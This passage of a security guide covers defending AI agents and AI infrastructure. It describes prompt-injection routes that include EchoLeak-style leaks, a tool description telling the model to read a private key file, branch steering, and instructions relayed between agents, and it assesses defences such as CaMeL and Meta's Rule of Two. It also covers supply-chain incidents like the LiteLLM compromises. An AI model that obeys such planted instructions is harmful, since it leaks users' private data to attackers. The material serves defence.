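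An agent that cannot send email may still be able to leak data by loading an image from a web address, as in EchoLeak, or by showing the user a link to click. Tools that are harmless separately, such as a file reader and a mail tool, can also be dangerous together. GitHub's official tool server carried this risk on its own because it could read public comments that anyone can write, open private code and publish changes. Vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route by which data leaves, but they cannot do this for a combination of tools that a customer put together.

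Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change records or settings, or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check must supervise the agent. The last property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers attacks that don't involve stealing data, such as altering a customer's bank details.

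Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The developer can let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real data, or restrict whom it can email without a person's approval. The insurer's agent has to read customers' messages and use their files, so the insurer can restrict only what the agent sends and changes.

### Where the rule is too coarse

The rule treats each property as either present or absent. An agent that can open one customer's file and an agent that can open a million both have access to private data, but hijacking the second would be far more serious.

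Restricting an agent to trusted recipients also leaves some attacks possible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a hijacked assistant could email a colleague and ask them to approve a risky request or ignore an alarm. An agent with only two of the properties in Meta's rule can still give false advice, and Meta says the rule does not cover such lesser harms.

Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, calls the rule a good starting point but objects that human approval shifts the burden to users, who often fail at it. Meta also acknowledges that a user might confirm a warning without reading it. The rule is still a useful first check because a team can apply it to an agent's tool list in a few minutes.

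### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, introduced CaMeL, which lets an agent handle private data and untrusted text together under strict control. CaMeL builds on Willison's "dual LLM" proposal, in which one model plans and uses tools while another reads untrusted text.

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to find a repairer's address in the latest email and send the repairer a reminder about Tuesday's inspection. Following the similar example in Willison (2025), *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, CaMeL would work like this:

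1. The planning model sees the employee's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it as coming from an outside source.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the reading model, which has no tools, and accepts only an email address in return.
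4. The address inherits the email's tag because it came from the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks its policy. If the address is on the insurer's list of known repairers, the message goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter asks the employee.

An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step, such as forwarding a claim file, because the planning model wrote the program before anyone opened the email. The instruction could still make the reading model return the attacker's address. The original dual LLM design had no defence against this, but CaMeL's tags let the interpreter catch it. The tags record both where a value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*).

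### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office tasks with planted attacks. An undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL's security guarantee comes from its design, so it holds even if the reading model fails to recognise an attack, provided that someone has written the right policies.

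Later tests found larger drops in performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) applied CaMeL to teams of agents doing multi-step professional tasks. The completion rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Agents that operate a computer through the screen lose more performance, because they normally look at the screen before each action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) presented a version of CaMeL for such agents, and it kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

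The worst result comes from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 60 tasks in which the agent must change its plan after reading something, such as a checkout page that tells it to log in first. CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four main models tested, while the same models completed between 10% and 60% without a defence. *AgentDyn* selects tasks that a fixed plan cannot handle, so a score near zero is unsurprising. But the paper also reports that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require replanning, which suggests that the 77% figure is too optimistic for open-ended work.

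This problem is especially awkward for the insurer's email agent, because CaMeL plans from a trusted request and the agent's request is the customer's email, which is untrusted. If the planning model read the email to decide what to do, an attacker could influence the plan. The insurer would have to write the plans itself, one for each common type of message.

### What CaMeL does not protect

CaMeL fixes the sequence of actions, but outside text can still affect their content. A hidden instruction in a document could make the model that reads it write a false summary, which the program would then send to the right person.

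An attacker may also be able to choose which of the plan's existing paths the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included closing any cookie notice, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

Protection can also fail when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which one agent read a database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. CaMeL protected each agent separately. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database, and the coordinating agent copied it into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed job applicants' details to the attacker.

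The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with the fix. But one model resisted every attack even without any defence, so the attacks were probably too weak to show how the designs would perform against a determined attacker.

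CaMeL also trusts the user and the tools, so it does not stop an attacker who puts instructions in a tool's description. Someone has to write and update its policies. Because they apply to individual tool calls, it is hard to express a requirement such as "resolve or escalate every security incident before finishing". Nikolaou and colleagues address this by checking the whole plan before it runs, although their method may reject some safe plans.

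### Simpler designs

Many companies do not need an agent that can write a new program for every request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, including the one CaMeL uses, and explain what an attacker could still do under each.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Cause the wrong listed action, if the attacker writes the request |
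| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the content or recipient of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text | Falsify the text or values that the reading model returns |
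| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before it reads outside text, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the deletion |

One of their examples is an assistant that manages an employee's email. They expect planning in advance to make it only slightly less useful, because its actions should rarely depend on outside messages. The insurer's agent is closer to another of their examples, a furniture shop's customer service chatbot, since both receive requests from untrusted people. For the chatbot, they suggest matching each request to a list of approved ones. They also suggest deleting the customer's words before the model writes a reply, so that a customer could not make it format the answer as a malicious link.

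### Tracking information with fewer interruptions

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried to make these defences less restrictive. The agents they describe label every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and record who may read it. Anything derived from several sources takes the strictest combination of their labels. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

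The software checks these labels before each important action. It allows the action if the agent decided on it using only trusted data. It also allows a message if every recipient may read everything in it. Otherwise, it asks a person.

FIDES, an earlier Microsoft system, hides untrusted text from the planning model but lets the model open it if necessary. From then on, the software treats the model's decisions as untrusted. Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, also gives the model the policies so it can look for a plan that complies. It can ask the user to approve a whole email instead of each action, so a genuine email listing ten jobs needs one approval instead of ten. But if the user approves a malicious email, everything that follows loses the protection.

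With OpenAI's o3-mini model, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. An agent that needed approval for every important action completed 24.3%. Prudentia reduces the number of approvals, but the researchers assumed that people would reject every malicious action when asked.

Agents still depend on approvals for much of their work. *Flowsh* (2026) tested a command-line tool that tracks information in a similar way. The agent completed 88.2% of knowledge tasks when it could get approval and 58.8% when every approval request was denied.

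### Narrow permissions

Ordinary access rules can stop many attacks without any tracking. Progent, a system that checks each tool call against rules about the tool and its inputs, reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, according to Singh and Srinivasa. The share of normal tasks completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. But on AgentDyn's longer tasks, Progent reduced GPT-4o's completion rate from 53% to 7%. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to the larger number of tools, which made it harder for Progent to identify the ones the agent needed.

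*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) tested a gateway that applies such rules. The gateway blocked 523 (88.9%) of the 588 AgentDojo attacks that the researchers could assess, and allowed every necessary action in 91 of the 97 normal tasks. The researchers checked recorded actions instead of running live agents, so an agent might complete fewer tasks in practice.

Attacks can get through if the rules limiting an agent's actions are incomplete. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), 18 attacks succeeded even with such limits enforced, four of them because the rules omitted a dangerous combination of actions.

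Rules that limit where an agent can send data should also cover what it sends. Singh and Srinivasa tested a coding agent that had to upload a report to an approved service, while a planted instruction told it to include a secret. Cutting the agent off from the network prevented any harm but also blocked legitimate uploads. When the researchers let a trusted program deliver approved requests, both the legitimate uploads and the theft succeeded. A filter that looked for complete lines from the secret file missed attacks that sent only the secret value. The experiments were small and used one model, but they show that an agent can still leak secrets when it can only send data to approved destinations.

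### Short-lived credentials and separate identities

An agent needs credentials, such as access keys, to use other systems. If its key lasts for months and opens every file, an attacker who steals it can keep opening those files long after the task ends. A short-lived key limits this to a few minutes. But an agent can follow an injected instruction immediately, while the key is still valid, so the key should also open only the files that the current task requires. Having separate software add the key to approved requests, so that the agent never sees it, is safer still.

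The agent should have its own account, separate from any employee's. Staff can then see in the logs what the agent did and disable it without locking anyone out. But they cannot use an identity check to tell whether the agent is following a genuine request or a planted one, because it uses the same account for both.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a system on simulated banking tasks and found that it blocked attempted payments to an attacker because the recipient was not on a list of known payees. The identity checks made no difference. The list also blocked a legitimate payment to someone new, which reduced normal task completion from 100% to 80%. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* likewise found that policy rules improved protection by 6.2 percentage points over ordinary role-based permissions, while cryptographic identity added only 0.8 points.

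### How well human approval works

Most of these designs ask a person to decide when the software cannot, but people who see many requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence that users have stopped reading, since most requests are probably harmless.

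The website Hyrax reports that in a test with dangerous commands, Anthropic's testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, but Anthropic had an interest in that result because it was making the classifier the default.

In a controlled study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people did better but still approved 40% of the requests in which an agent went beyond its task. Writing their own rules in advance did not help. In the first group of 94 participants, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions one at a time. The insurer should therefore have its security team write the rules instead of each employee.

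Poorly designed approval requests are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent take any action without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Even careful reviewers can miss data hidden in invisible characters, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn, so software should remove those characters before anyone reads a draft.

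If the insurer's agent answers 2,000 emails a day and checking each reply takes 30 seconds, staff would spend nearly 17 hours a day on approvals. Most replies would be harmless, so the staff's attention would probably drift. The insurer should require approval only for a few risky actions, and each request should show the recipient, the data involved and where that data came from.

### Redesigning the insurer's email agent

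In the new design, ordinary software controls the process instead of the agent's model:

1. The software matches the sender's address to a customer record. It obtains a read-only key that opens only that customer's file and expires after ten minutes.
2. A model without tools reads the message and chooses a category from a fixed list, such as "claim status" or "question about cover".
3. The software follows the insurer's written procedure for that category and retrieves only the details it needs.
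4. The model drafts a reply from the message and those details, still without tools.
5. The software checks the draft and sends it to the address in the customer's record, or passes it to staff.

The windscreen attack described earlier would now fail. The message might still cause the model to request another policyholder's file, but the model has no way to open it, and the key would not work for that file anyway.

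| Permission before | Permission after | Attack stopped | Work that now needs staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open any customer's file | Read selected details from the sender's own file | Theft of other customers' data | Requests from relatives or brokers |
| Send mail to any address | Reply only to the address on record | Sending data to strangers, or fraudulent mail to others | Messages to repairers and new addresses |
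| Include any link, image or attachment | Send plain text with links from an approved list | Leaks through web addresses, as in EchoLeak | Sending documents |
| Change bank details and close complaints | Suggest changes for staff to approve | Diverted payments and hidden complaints | All changes to records |
| Choose any sequence of actions | Follow a fixed procedure for each category | Unexpected combinations of tools | Unusual requests, or several requests in one email |
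| Save free-text notes | Save only the date and category | Planted instructions that affect later tasks | Written summaries of conversations |
| Search every document in the retrieval store | Search only the insurer's own documents | False advice planted in outside documents | Questions about repairers' prices |

An attacker who has broken into a customer's mailbox could still receive that customer's details, so the insurer should require a login before revealing anything sensitive. A repairer's estimate could also contain planted text that makes the model give the customer a false phone number or wrong advice about cover. The software can reject phone numbers and account numbers that are not on the insurer's list, but it cannot reliably detect wrong advice, so staff should approve any reply that accepts or refuses a claim.

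The new agent still has all three properties in Meta's rule, since it reads outside text, uses private data and sends email. But the only private data it can send belongs to the customer who receives it. Meta allows a reliable automatic check in place of human supervision, and the fixed recipient and restricted key could reasonably count as one.

Before building the new agent, the insurer should sort a month of old messages into the proposed categories to see how many would go to staff and whether the savings justify the project. Once the agent is built, the insurer should repeat its injection tests, but with testers writing the model's output themselves, as if they had hijacked it completely. If they still cannot obtain another customer's data, the protection of that data does not depend on how well the model resists injection.

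## Securing the gateways, tool servers and packages around the models

The insurer's redesigned email agent can open only one customer's file at a time, but its requests still pass through a gateway that holds access keys for every model the insurer rents. An attacker who controls the gateway can copy the keys and read the messages without having to trick the agent.

Much of the software that connects models to a business holds valuable keys and changes quickly. LiteLLM, a popular open-source AI gateway, went from version 1.82 in March 2026 to version 1.107 in October. Developers often install such software with a single command and no review. Sometimes they don't know they have it, because it was installed with another package (code that programmers download and build into their own programs).

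Attackers are already looking for these systems. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that decoy servers run by Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, recorded live attacks on LiteLLM and tool servers. The attackers stole credentials, ran commands and mined cryptocurrency. Amazon's decoys recorded attackers using an AI tool to search for keys in LiteLLM and Dify, another application, according to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*. Decoys are good evidence that attackers are trying, but they don't measure how many real companies have lost keys this way.

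### How attackers reached LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM's developers distribute it through the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions there. The campaign, which Datadog Security Labs attributes to a group called TeamPCP, had already passed through several other projects. One was Trivy, an open-source security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their own code. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give the company's account of what went wrong:

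1. LiteLLM's build system did not specify a version of Trivy, so it ran one that the attackers had altered.
2. The scanner ran in the same environment as the step that publishes new releases.
3. That environment contained long-lived publishing credentials, which the altered scanner could read.
4. The attackers used those credentials to publish the malicious versions.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when PyPI blocked further downloads. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, since PyPI imposed the quarantine and published the timing of each stage. LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed the package within about five hours of the upload.

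The malicious versions of LiteLLM had more than 119,000 downloads, or nearly 800 a minute. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest. The number of affected companies is much lower, because automated systems may install the same package many times a day.

The malware collected passwords, cloud access keys, database credentials and the keys that administrators use to log in to servers. It encrypted them and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. Willison (2026) lists other files it took, including command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. The second malicious version also added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so even an unrelated Python program on the same machine could trigger the malware. Companies running LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of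 the gateway, were safe because the image used fixed versions of its packages.

Mercor, a recruiting startup whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, was the first organisation to confirm a breach, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) told the experts it works with that an intruder had downloaded their personal information. The intruder had access from March 24 to 30, although the malicious package was gone from PyPI after the first day. An extortion group claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data, including video interviews and passports.

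Nobody has published a reliable count of the victims. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, but it had an obvious reason to say so. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reported in August that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, though attackers may never have used many of them. TechRadar reported the same month, in *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*, that data from some very large organisations had leaked online, so Mercor was probably not the only company to lose data.

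### The second LiteLLM compromise

After March, LiteLLM's developers separated the stages of their build system and began signing their Docker images, so that customers could detect a release made with stolen publishing credentials. On October 21, 2026, an attacker published malware through the new build system.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May, when someone mistakenly published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The company quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On October 10, the attacker used the key to enter that system and found an access token for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The token belonged to the account's owner, gave full control over the code, and worked without a further two-factor login. The attacker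 then created automated jobs that collected more credentials, including two engineers' tokens.

LiteLLM normally required approval from a device kept in its office for each release. That week, the company had relaxed the rule so that any engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it, and the attacker used a different stolen token for each step. The stricter rule might not have helped, because the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove it.

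LiteLLM's own release system published the malicious version, 1.107.0, with a LiteLLM signature, so checking the signature would not have warned customers. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that the official Docker image labels `latest` and `main-stable` both pointed to infected copies. The package stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. The Docker images stayed up almost an hour longer, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release were not affected.

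This malware also ran whenever Python started. Singh (2026) reports in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that it stole credentials and installed a second program for continued access. Cornelißen adds that it copied the model providers' keys from the gateway's database and requested the cloud credentials assigned to the server it ran on.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the credentials could reach. Criminals do this to run models at the victim's expense, which is known as LLMjacking. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by October 26, but five days is a short time to discover one.

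### Gateways left open to the internet

Attackers can steal from many gateways without using malware. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet, of which 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no key. It also reports a flaw that let outsiders open a session with an invented access token, and another, in a feature for writing custom guardrails, that let a logged-in user run commands with full control of the server.

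Only the insurer's own staff and agents use its gateway, so the insurer should keep it off the public internet. The scan covered only public gateways, whose owners may be less careful than average, so the share of all gateways with a default key could be lower than in the scan.

### ShadowMQ, a flaw that spread through copied code

An inference server is a program that runs an open-weight model and answers requests from other software. The insurer needs one for its claims model. In 2025, the vendor Oligo Security described a serious flaw in several of the most widely used inference servers, including software from NVIDIA and Microsoft and the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang.

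These servers used ZeroMQ, a library for sending messages between programs, and rebuilt incoming messages with pickle. Rebuilding a malicious message this way can run code, just as loading a malicious pickle model file can. An attacker with access to the server's message channel could therefore take over the machine without touching the model.

The Hacker News (2025) traces the flaw to Meta's framework for its Llama models. Programmers on other projects had copied the code, sometimes line by line, a pattern Oligo calls ShadowMQ. Fixing Meta's version did not fix the copies, and a company could not have found them by searching its bill of materials for Meta's software, because such lists usually record whole packages rather than copied code. The insurer should update its inference server promptly and allow only the machines that need its message channel to connect to it.

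### Instructions hidden in a tool's description

When an agent connects to a tool server, the server sends a list of its tools with a description of each. The agent's software puts these descriptions into the model's context so that the model can choose a tool. Whoever writes a description can therefore add instructions to the model's context during every task, even if the model never calls that tool.

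In April 2025, the startup Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack with a tool that appeared to add two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read a private key file and include the contents as an extra input. A user who approved the request might have seen only a simple sum. Some applications show users a shortened description, so staff who review a tool server should read the full descriptions that the model receives.

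A tool server can also change after a company approves it. A supplier that hosts the server can alter its tool descriptions or code without the customer installing anything. The insurer's software can record a hash of the approved descriptions and disconnect the server if they change. This check won't detect code changes that leave the descriptions the same, so the insurer should prefer to host a fixed copy of the server.

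Running a copy is also risky because the server's code gets access to the insurer's machine. In April 2026, OX Security reported that the official software kit for MCP runs whatever command its settings contain when it starts a local server. LiteLLM, which was affected, now allows only administrators to add such a server.

**A malicious mail server.** In September 2025, the security vendor Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a tool server that let agents send mail through the commercial email service Postmark, was secretly copying its users' emails. Postmark had not made the server. Earlier versions worked normally, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every message to an outside address. The insurer's mail tool server also comes from an outside developer, and a similar attack would expose customers' details without any prompt injection. The new email agent's fixed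 recipient would not prevent this, because the tool server would add the extra address after the insurer's software had checked the draft.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports ordinary security flaws in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source tool servers and signs of malicious or manipulative tool descriptions in 5.5%. These figures come mainly from automated scanners, which can raise false alarms.

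Skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a task, carry similar risks. In February 2026, Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for users of the OpenClaw agent, and classified 341 (12%) as malicious. Many included instructions to install malware presented as a required program. But 335 of the 341 appeared to belong to one campaign, so the 12% rate is better evidence of how easily one attacker could add malicious skills to an open marketplace than of how often skills in general are malicious.

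### The theft of Salesloft Drift's access tokens

A company can also be exposed through an AI service it never installs. Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, saved conversations with potential buyers to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and support records. Each customer had given Drift an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service use another without a password.

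In August 2025, attackers stole these tokens from Salesloft and used them to copy data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts. The Hacker News (2025) dates the thefts to August 8–18 and reports that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. Because the stolen tokens were already authorised, the attackers did not have to trick the chat agent, and customers' strong passwords and two-factor login did not stop them.

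The incident was also wider than it first appeared. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) first described the attack as one on Salesforce accounts. Two days later, Larsen, Lin and colleagues advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. Attackers had also used Drift tokens to read a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Google, Salesforce and Salesloft revoked the tokens they controlled, but Wiz advised customers to replace the credentials of every other service connected to Drift as well, which they could only do quickly if they had a list of those connections.

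### Five controls, in order

Companies should start by pinning every package they use to an exact version. A lock file records the version and hash of each package, including those that other packages bring in, and the installer rejects anything that does not match. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` does not create a proper lock file, because it leaves out the hashes. Companies should also pin Docker images by hash instead of using a tag such as `latest`. They should pin the tools that build and check software too, because attackers got into LiteLLM through an unpinned scanner.

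But a company cannot stay on one version forever. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a newer one. Version 1.82.6 contained no malware, but it later turned out to have a SQL injection flaw in the code that checks access keys, which LiteLLM fixed in version 1.83.7.

The second control is to delay updates for a few days, so that other people have time to discover malware. PyPI gives the example of a three-day delay, which the installers uv and pip can enforce. That would have kept out all three malicious LiteLLM versions. It would probably not have stopped postmark-mcp, whose malicious version was available for about a week. Urgent security fixes need an exception, and someone should check each one before installing it. LiteLLM now gives some organisations the fixes for its most serious flaws privately before publishing them,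 because attackers can use a public fix to work out the flaw.

Next, the insurer should keep an approved list of packages, tool servers, skills and connected services, and block the rest. Each entry should name the employee responsible for it, the version, the data it can reach and the credentials it holds. The list stops employees from connecting an unknown mail server, and a Drift customer could have used one to identify which tokens to replace. It would not have excluded LiteLLM, which many companies would have approved. A shorter list is also safer. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the model provider Mistral's Python package, but LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using that package.

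Isolating keys limits the loss if malware still gets in. A gateway must hold the keys to the models, but its server should hold nothing else of value. The insurer should keep customer files, code and cloud administration on other machines with other credentials. It should also give each application its own key with a spending limit, so that it can revoke one key without stopping the other applications. Short-lived credentials are better where a supplier offers them, because the attackers could still use LiteLLM's long-lived publishing credentials after the scan had ended.

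The last control is a limit on outgoing traffic. The gateway needs to contact only a few model providers and the insurer's own systems, so a firewall can block everything else. Both LiteLLM attacks sent stolen credentials to domains that imitated LiteLLM's name. A person reading the logs could easily have missed these transfers, but such a firewall would have stopped them. An attacker might still send data through a permitted service, as happened with EchoLeak. The firewall also can't protect data that leaves from a supplier's computers, as it does with a service like Drift. In that case, the insurer can ask whether the supplier holding its records will accept a token only from known internet addresses.

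### The insurer's response to a compromised gateway

Suppose the insurer had set its gateway to install the newest version of LiteLLM, and it updated to 1.107.0 at noon UTC on October 21. The security team hears about the attack at 3 p.m. The attacker began testing stolen Amazon credentials about an hour later, so the order in which the team works could matter a great deal.

The team disconnects the gateway from the network and saves a copy of its disk and memory. This stops the email agent and the staff's policy assistant, but both can wait a day. The team then lists every credential that the gateway's server could reach, including those belonging to other Python programs on the same machine, and revokes them in this order:

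| Order | Credentials to revoke | What an attacker could do with them | Logs to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cloud account keys, including those assigned to the server | Create new keys, copy stored data, run models at the insurer's expense | Cloud audit log, for new users or keys and unusual requests to list models |
| 2 | Tokens for the code repository and build system | Put malware into the insurer's own software | Repository log, for new branches, build jobs or approval rules |
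| 3 | Passwords for customer files, the retrieval store and mail | Steal customers' data | Database and mail logs, for bulk reads and unknown addresses |
| 4 | Model providers' keys | Run up bills, and perhaps read files stored with the provider | Provider's usage records, for sudden increases or unfamiliar models |
| 5 | The gateway's master key and the keys it issued | Use the gateway as staff or as an administrator | Gateway log, for new keys and changed settings |
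| 6 | Server login keys and remaining passwords | Move to other machines | Login records on every machine that accepts them |

Cloud and repository credentials come first because an attacker can use them to create new credentials that still work after the team revokes the old ones. The providers' keys can wait a little because misusing them mostly costs money, and the team can set a low spending limit immediately. If the insurer lets a provider store customers' documents, those keys should move up to third place.

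The team should revoke the old keys before it creates replacements, even if this interrupts service. It should create the new ones on a clean computer and keep them off the old gateway. Some cloud systems issue temporary sessions that outlast the original key, so the team must end those separately. It should then try each old key to confirm that it no longer works. LiteLLM's developers had put the key that leaked in May on their list of keys to revoke, and this test would have shown them that it still worked.

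The team first checks deployment records to confirm when the malicious version arrived and whether any other machine installed it. It then looks for the malware's startup files, `cook.pth` and `sitecustomize.py`, although a legitimate file can also be named `sitecustomize.py`. Next, it searches the network logs for connections to the attacker's domain. If the logs are complete and contain no such connections, the attacker may not have received the credentials, but the team should still revoke them.

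The search of the other logs should run from noon on October 21 until well after the team has revoked the last key. Mercor's intruder had access for six days, so a search limited to the hours when the package was online could miss most of the damage. The team should also treat the logs as sensitive. A flaw that LiteLLM disclosed in March could copy access keys into its logs, so an attacker who read old logs might have found keys that the gateway no longer used.

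The gateway also handled every question and answer, and some contained customers' medical details. The team should find out which questions and answers the gateway stored and tell the insurer's lawyers.

The insurer can then build a new gateway on a fresh server, using an earlier version whose hash it has recorded. It should reread the supplier's incident report over the following days and adjust its search if the report changes. Wang acknowledges that some of LiteLLM's first updates were wrong or incomplete, and the advice to Drift's customers changed within two days.

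## Choosing and testing AI security products

A company can protect a gateway largely with ordinary tools such as lock files and firewalls. Security vendors also sell products specifically for AI systems, and often cite alarming figures about AI breaches to promote them. A buyer should check what those figures count, then test whether a product stops the attacks that would hurt its own business.

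### How often companies report AI breaches

The best-known figure comes from IBM's yearly Cost of a Data Breach Report (2026), which found that more than 20% of organisations had suffered a breach targeting AI models or applications. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out the survey. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored it and analysed the results. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, gives the share as 21%, up from 13% a year earlier, and defines an AI-related breach as one that compromises AI systems, training data or infrastructure.

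All 602 organisations in the survey had suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026, so the 21% does not apply to companies in general. The definition is also broad enough to include a badly configured cloud server that happens to run a model. The two most common causes, at 27% each, were cloud misconfigurations and compromised APIs (connections between programs), applications or plug-ins. Another headline figure, that one in four malicious breaches was AI-enabled, refers to attackers' use of AI, mainly for deepfake impersonation and malware.

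IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls for AI. This figure is less striking given that only 40% of organisations in the survey used such controls at all. Incident rates were similar for open-source AI and AI from outside vendors, so the choice between them probably matters less than how a company sets up the AI.

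Surveys report very different rates of security incidents involving AI agents. VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* separates confirmed incidents from near-misses. Two surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, do not make that distinction in their headline figures (*More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, 2026; *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments*, 2026). Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, counted suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones.

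| Survey | Who paid | Responses | What counted | Share in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | VentureBeat | 107 | Confirmed agent security incident | 18% |
| VentureBeat | VentureBeat | 107 | Confirmed incident or near-miss | 54% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Zenity, an agent security vendor | 445 | Security incident involving an agent | 47% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security, an agent security vendor | 418 | Agent-related incident | 65% |
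| Gravitee | Gravitee | 750 | Confirmed or suspected security or privacy incident | 88% |

Both vendors that paid for the Cloud Security Alliance surveys also helped write the questions. VentureBeat had no such sponsor, but its respondents chose to take part and most worked at mid-sized companies.

Of the 302 security leaders that Gartner (2025) surveyed, 32% reported an attack on an AI application through its prompt, and 29% reported one on the infrastructure behind such applications. Many of those attacks may have failed. Gartner (2026) counts applications instead of companies, and puts the share that had a major security incident in 2025 at 3%. If incidents were independent, a company with 20 applications would have had about a 46% chance of at least one that year, so a low rate per application is compatible with a high rate per company.

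No survey gives the insurer a reliable probability of being breached, but surveys are more consistent about how attackers get in. OWASP (2026) reviewed incidents from January to early April 2026 and found that attacks and system failures increasingly affected agents' identities, the software that coordinates agents, and supply chains, more than models' outputs alone.

VentureBeat's data suggest the same. Of the 74 companies where some agents shared credentials, 63.5% had an incident or near-miss, compared with 40.9% of the 22 where every agent had its own. With so few companies in the second group, the difference could be due to chance. But separate credentials are cheap, so the insurer should give each agent its own before it buys a product to monitor them.

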